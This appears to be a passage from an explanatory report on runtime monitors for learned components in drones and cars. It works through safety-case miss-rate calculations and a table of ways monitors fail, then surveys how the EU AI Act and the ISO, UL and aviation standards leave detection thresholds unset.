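- In operation, the detector checks that the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. An alarm may lead to a fallback, and repeated alarms may require engineers to retrain the model and revise the case.

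To set a requirement for the drone, suppose its operator will tolerate one harmful landing per million and one landing in 10,000 is hazardous. If every miss causes harm, the monitor may miss at most 1% of hazards:

(1 / 1,000,000) / (1 / 10,000) = 0.01

The operator can then set a maximum false alarm rate based on how many cancelled safe landings it can tolerate. If one landing in 1,000 turns out to be hazardous, the permitted miss rate falls to 0.1%, so the safety case must also include evidence for the estimate of how often hazards occur.

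*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) includes a safety assurance case for a car approaching a stopped vehicle, and evaluates its monitor by safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. Such measurements apply only to the combination of monitor, model and setting tested. Guerin and colleagues stress that a monitoring method may perform differently with another model or in another setting. Hodge and colleagues note that safety cases often use general patterns of argument that do not show how the evidence for a learned component relates to the safety of the whole system.

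The monitor can also fail, so the safety case has to cover its faults. The faults in this table come from Hodge and colleagues and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, and the drone examples are hypothetical.

| Fault in the monitor | Example | Useful evidence or protection |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in coverage | No test included smoke without flames | Results for each kind of hazard, with known gaps listed |
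| Dependence on the monitored model | Glare corrupts the features that both use | A separate sensor, or tests with damaged images |
| Late answer | The alarm comes after touchdown | A worst-case response time |
| Old data | The monitor checks a picture from two seconds ago | A maximum age for data, and a fallback when data are older |
| Wrong threshold | Mislabelled pictures made it too high | Checked labels and separate test data |
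| Outage | A remote service goes offline | Local protection that works without it |
| Too many alarms | Forty alarms are waiting for one operator | Tests at the busiest expected times |
| Later changes | Engineers replace the camera | New tests of every claim the change affects |

A review by Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer consider the worst case. It also cites a test of 20 detection methods in which mislabelled training data clearly reduced overall performance, in ways that were hard to predict.

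For each condition a monitor checks, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying the assumption being checked, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who must resolve the problem. For the burning roof, the safety case might specify that heat is read ten times a second, that the drone must climb within half a second if the reading passes a set temperature limit, and that a named operator decides when it may try again.

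### What do the rules require?

The EU AI Act places special duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, point out that it requires providers to monitor these systems after they reach the market but does not prescribe a technique. Three of its articles are especially relevant:

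- Article 14 covers human oversight. People must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, and override or stop it.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to provide robustness.
- Article 72 covers post-market monitoring. Providers must collect and analyse data about a system's performance throughout its lifetime. This is separate from runtime monitoring.

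None of these articles sets a maximum miss rate or false alarm rate. The high-risk duties also do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even then, these articles will not apply directly to cars and drones covered by the EU's separate vehicle and aviation laws. The Act requires the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 15, into account when it writes new rules under those laws. A general-purpose coding agent is not on the list of high-risk uses, although someone could use one for a listed purpose.

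ISO 26262, a standard covering hazards caused by faults in cars' electronic systems, sets numerical targets for detecting or tolerating random hardware faults. The main target for the highest risk class is 99%. Engineers can calculate this figure because they can list a component's possible faults and estimate how often each occurs, but they have no such list of novel situations.

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera system misreading an unusual scene. It requires developers to define an acceptable level of risk and show that the vehicle meets it, but lets them choose the figures. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but doesn't set a pass mark for monitors.

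Guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, calls for monitoring operating conditions and unfamiliar inputs. ASTM F3269 describes how to use run-time assurance to limit the behaviour of complex aircraft functions. Neither gives a general detection rate that a monitor of unfamiliar situations must reach.

Flehmig and colleagues note that ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, suggests that highly autonomous systems probably belong to a class whose risks current safety methods can't reduce enough. They propose combining a detector of unfamiliar inputs with information about the system's internal operations, so that a person can judge whether an alarm signals a failure or a successful adaptation. Their design is conceptual, so it doesn't supply a performance level either.

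Hodge and colleagues call for a standard that defines how to measure and validate detectors of unfamiliar inputs in autonomous systems. Because a missed hazard matters more on a passenger aircraft than on a warehouse robot, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* leaves numerical thresholds to standards for each field. Until those standards exist, developers have to set their own thresholds, using their own estimates of how often the system will meet hazards nobody planned for.
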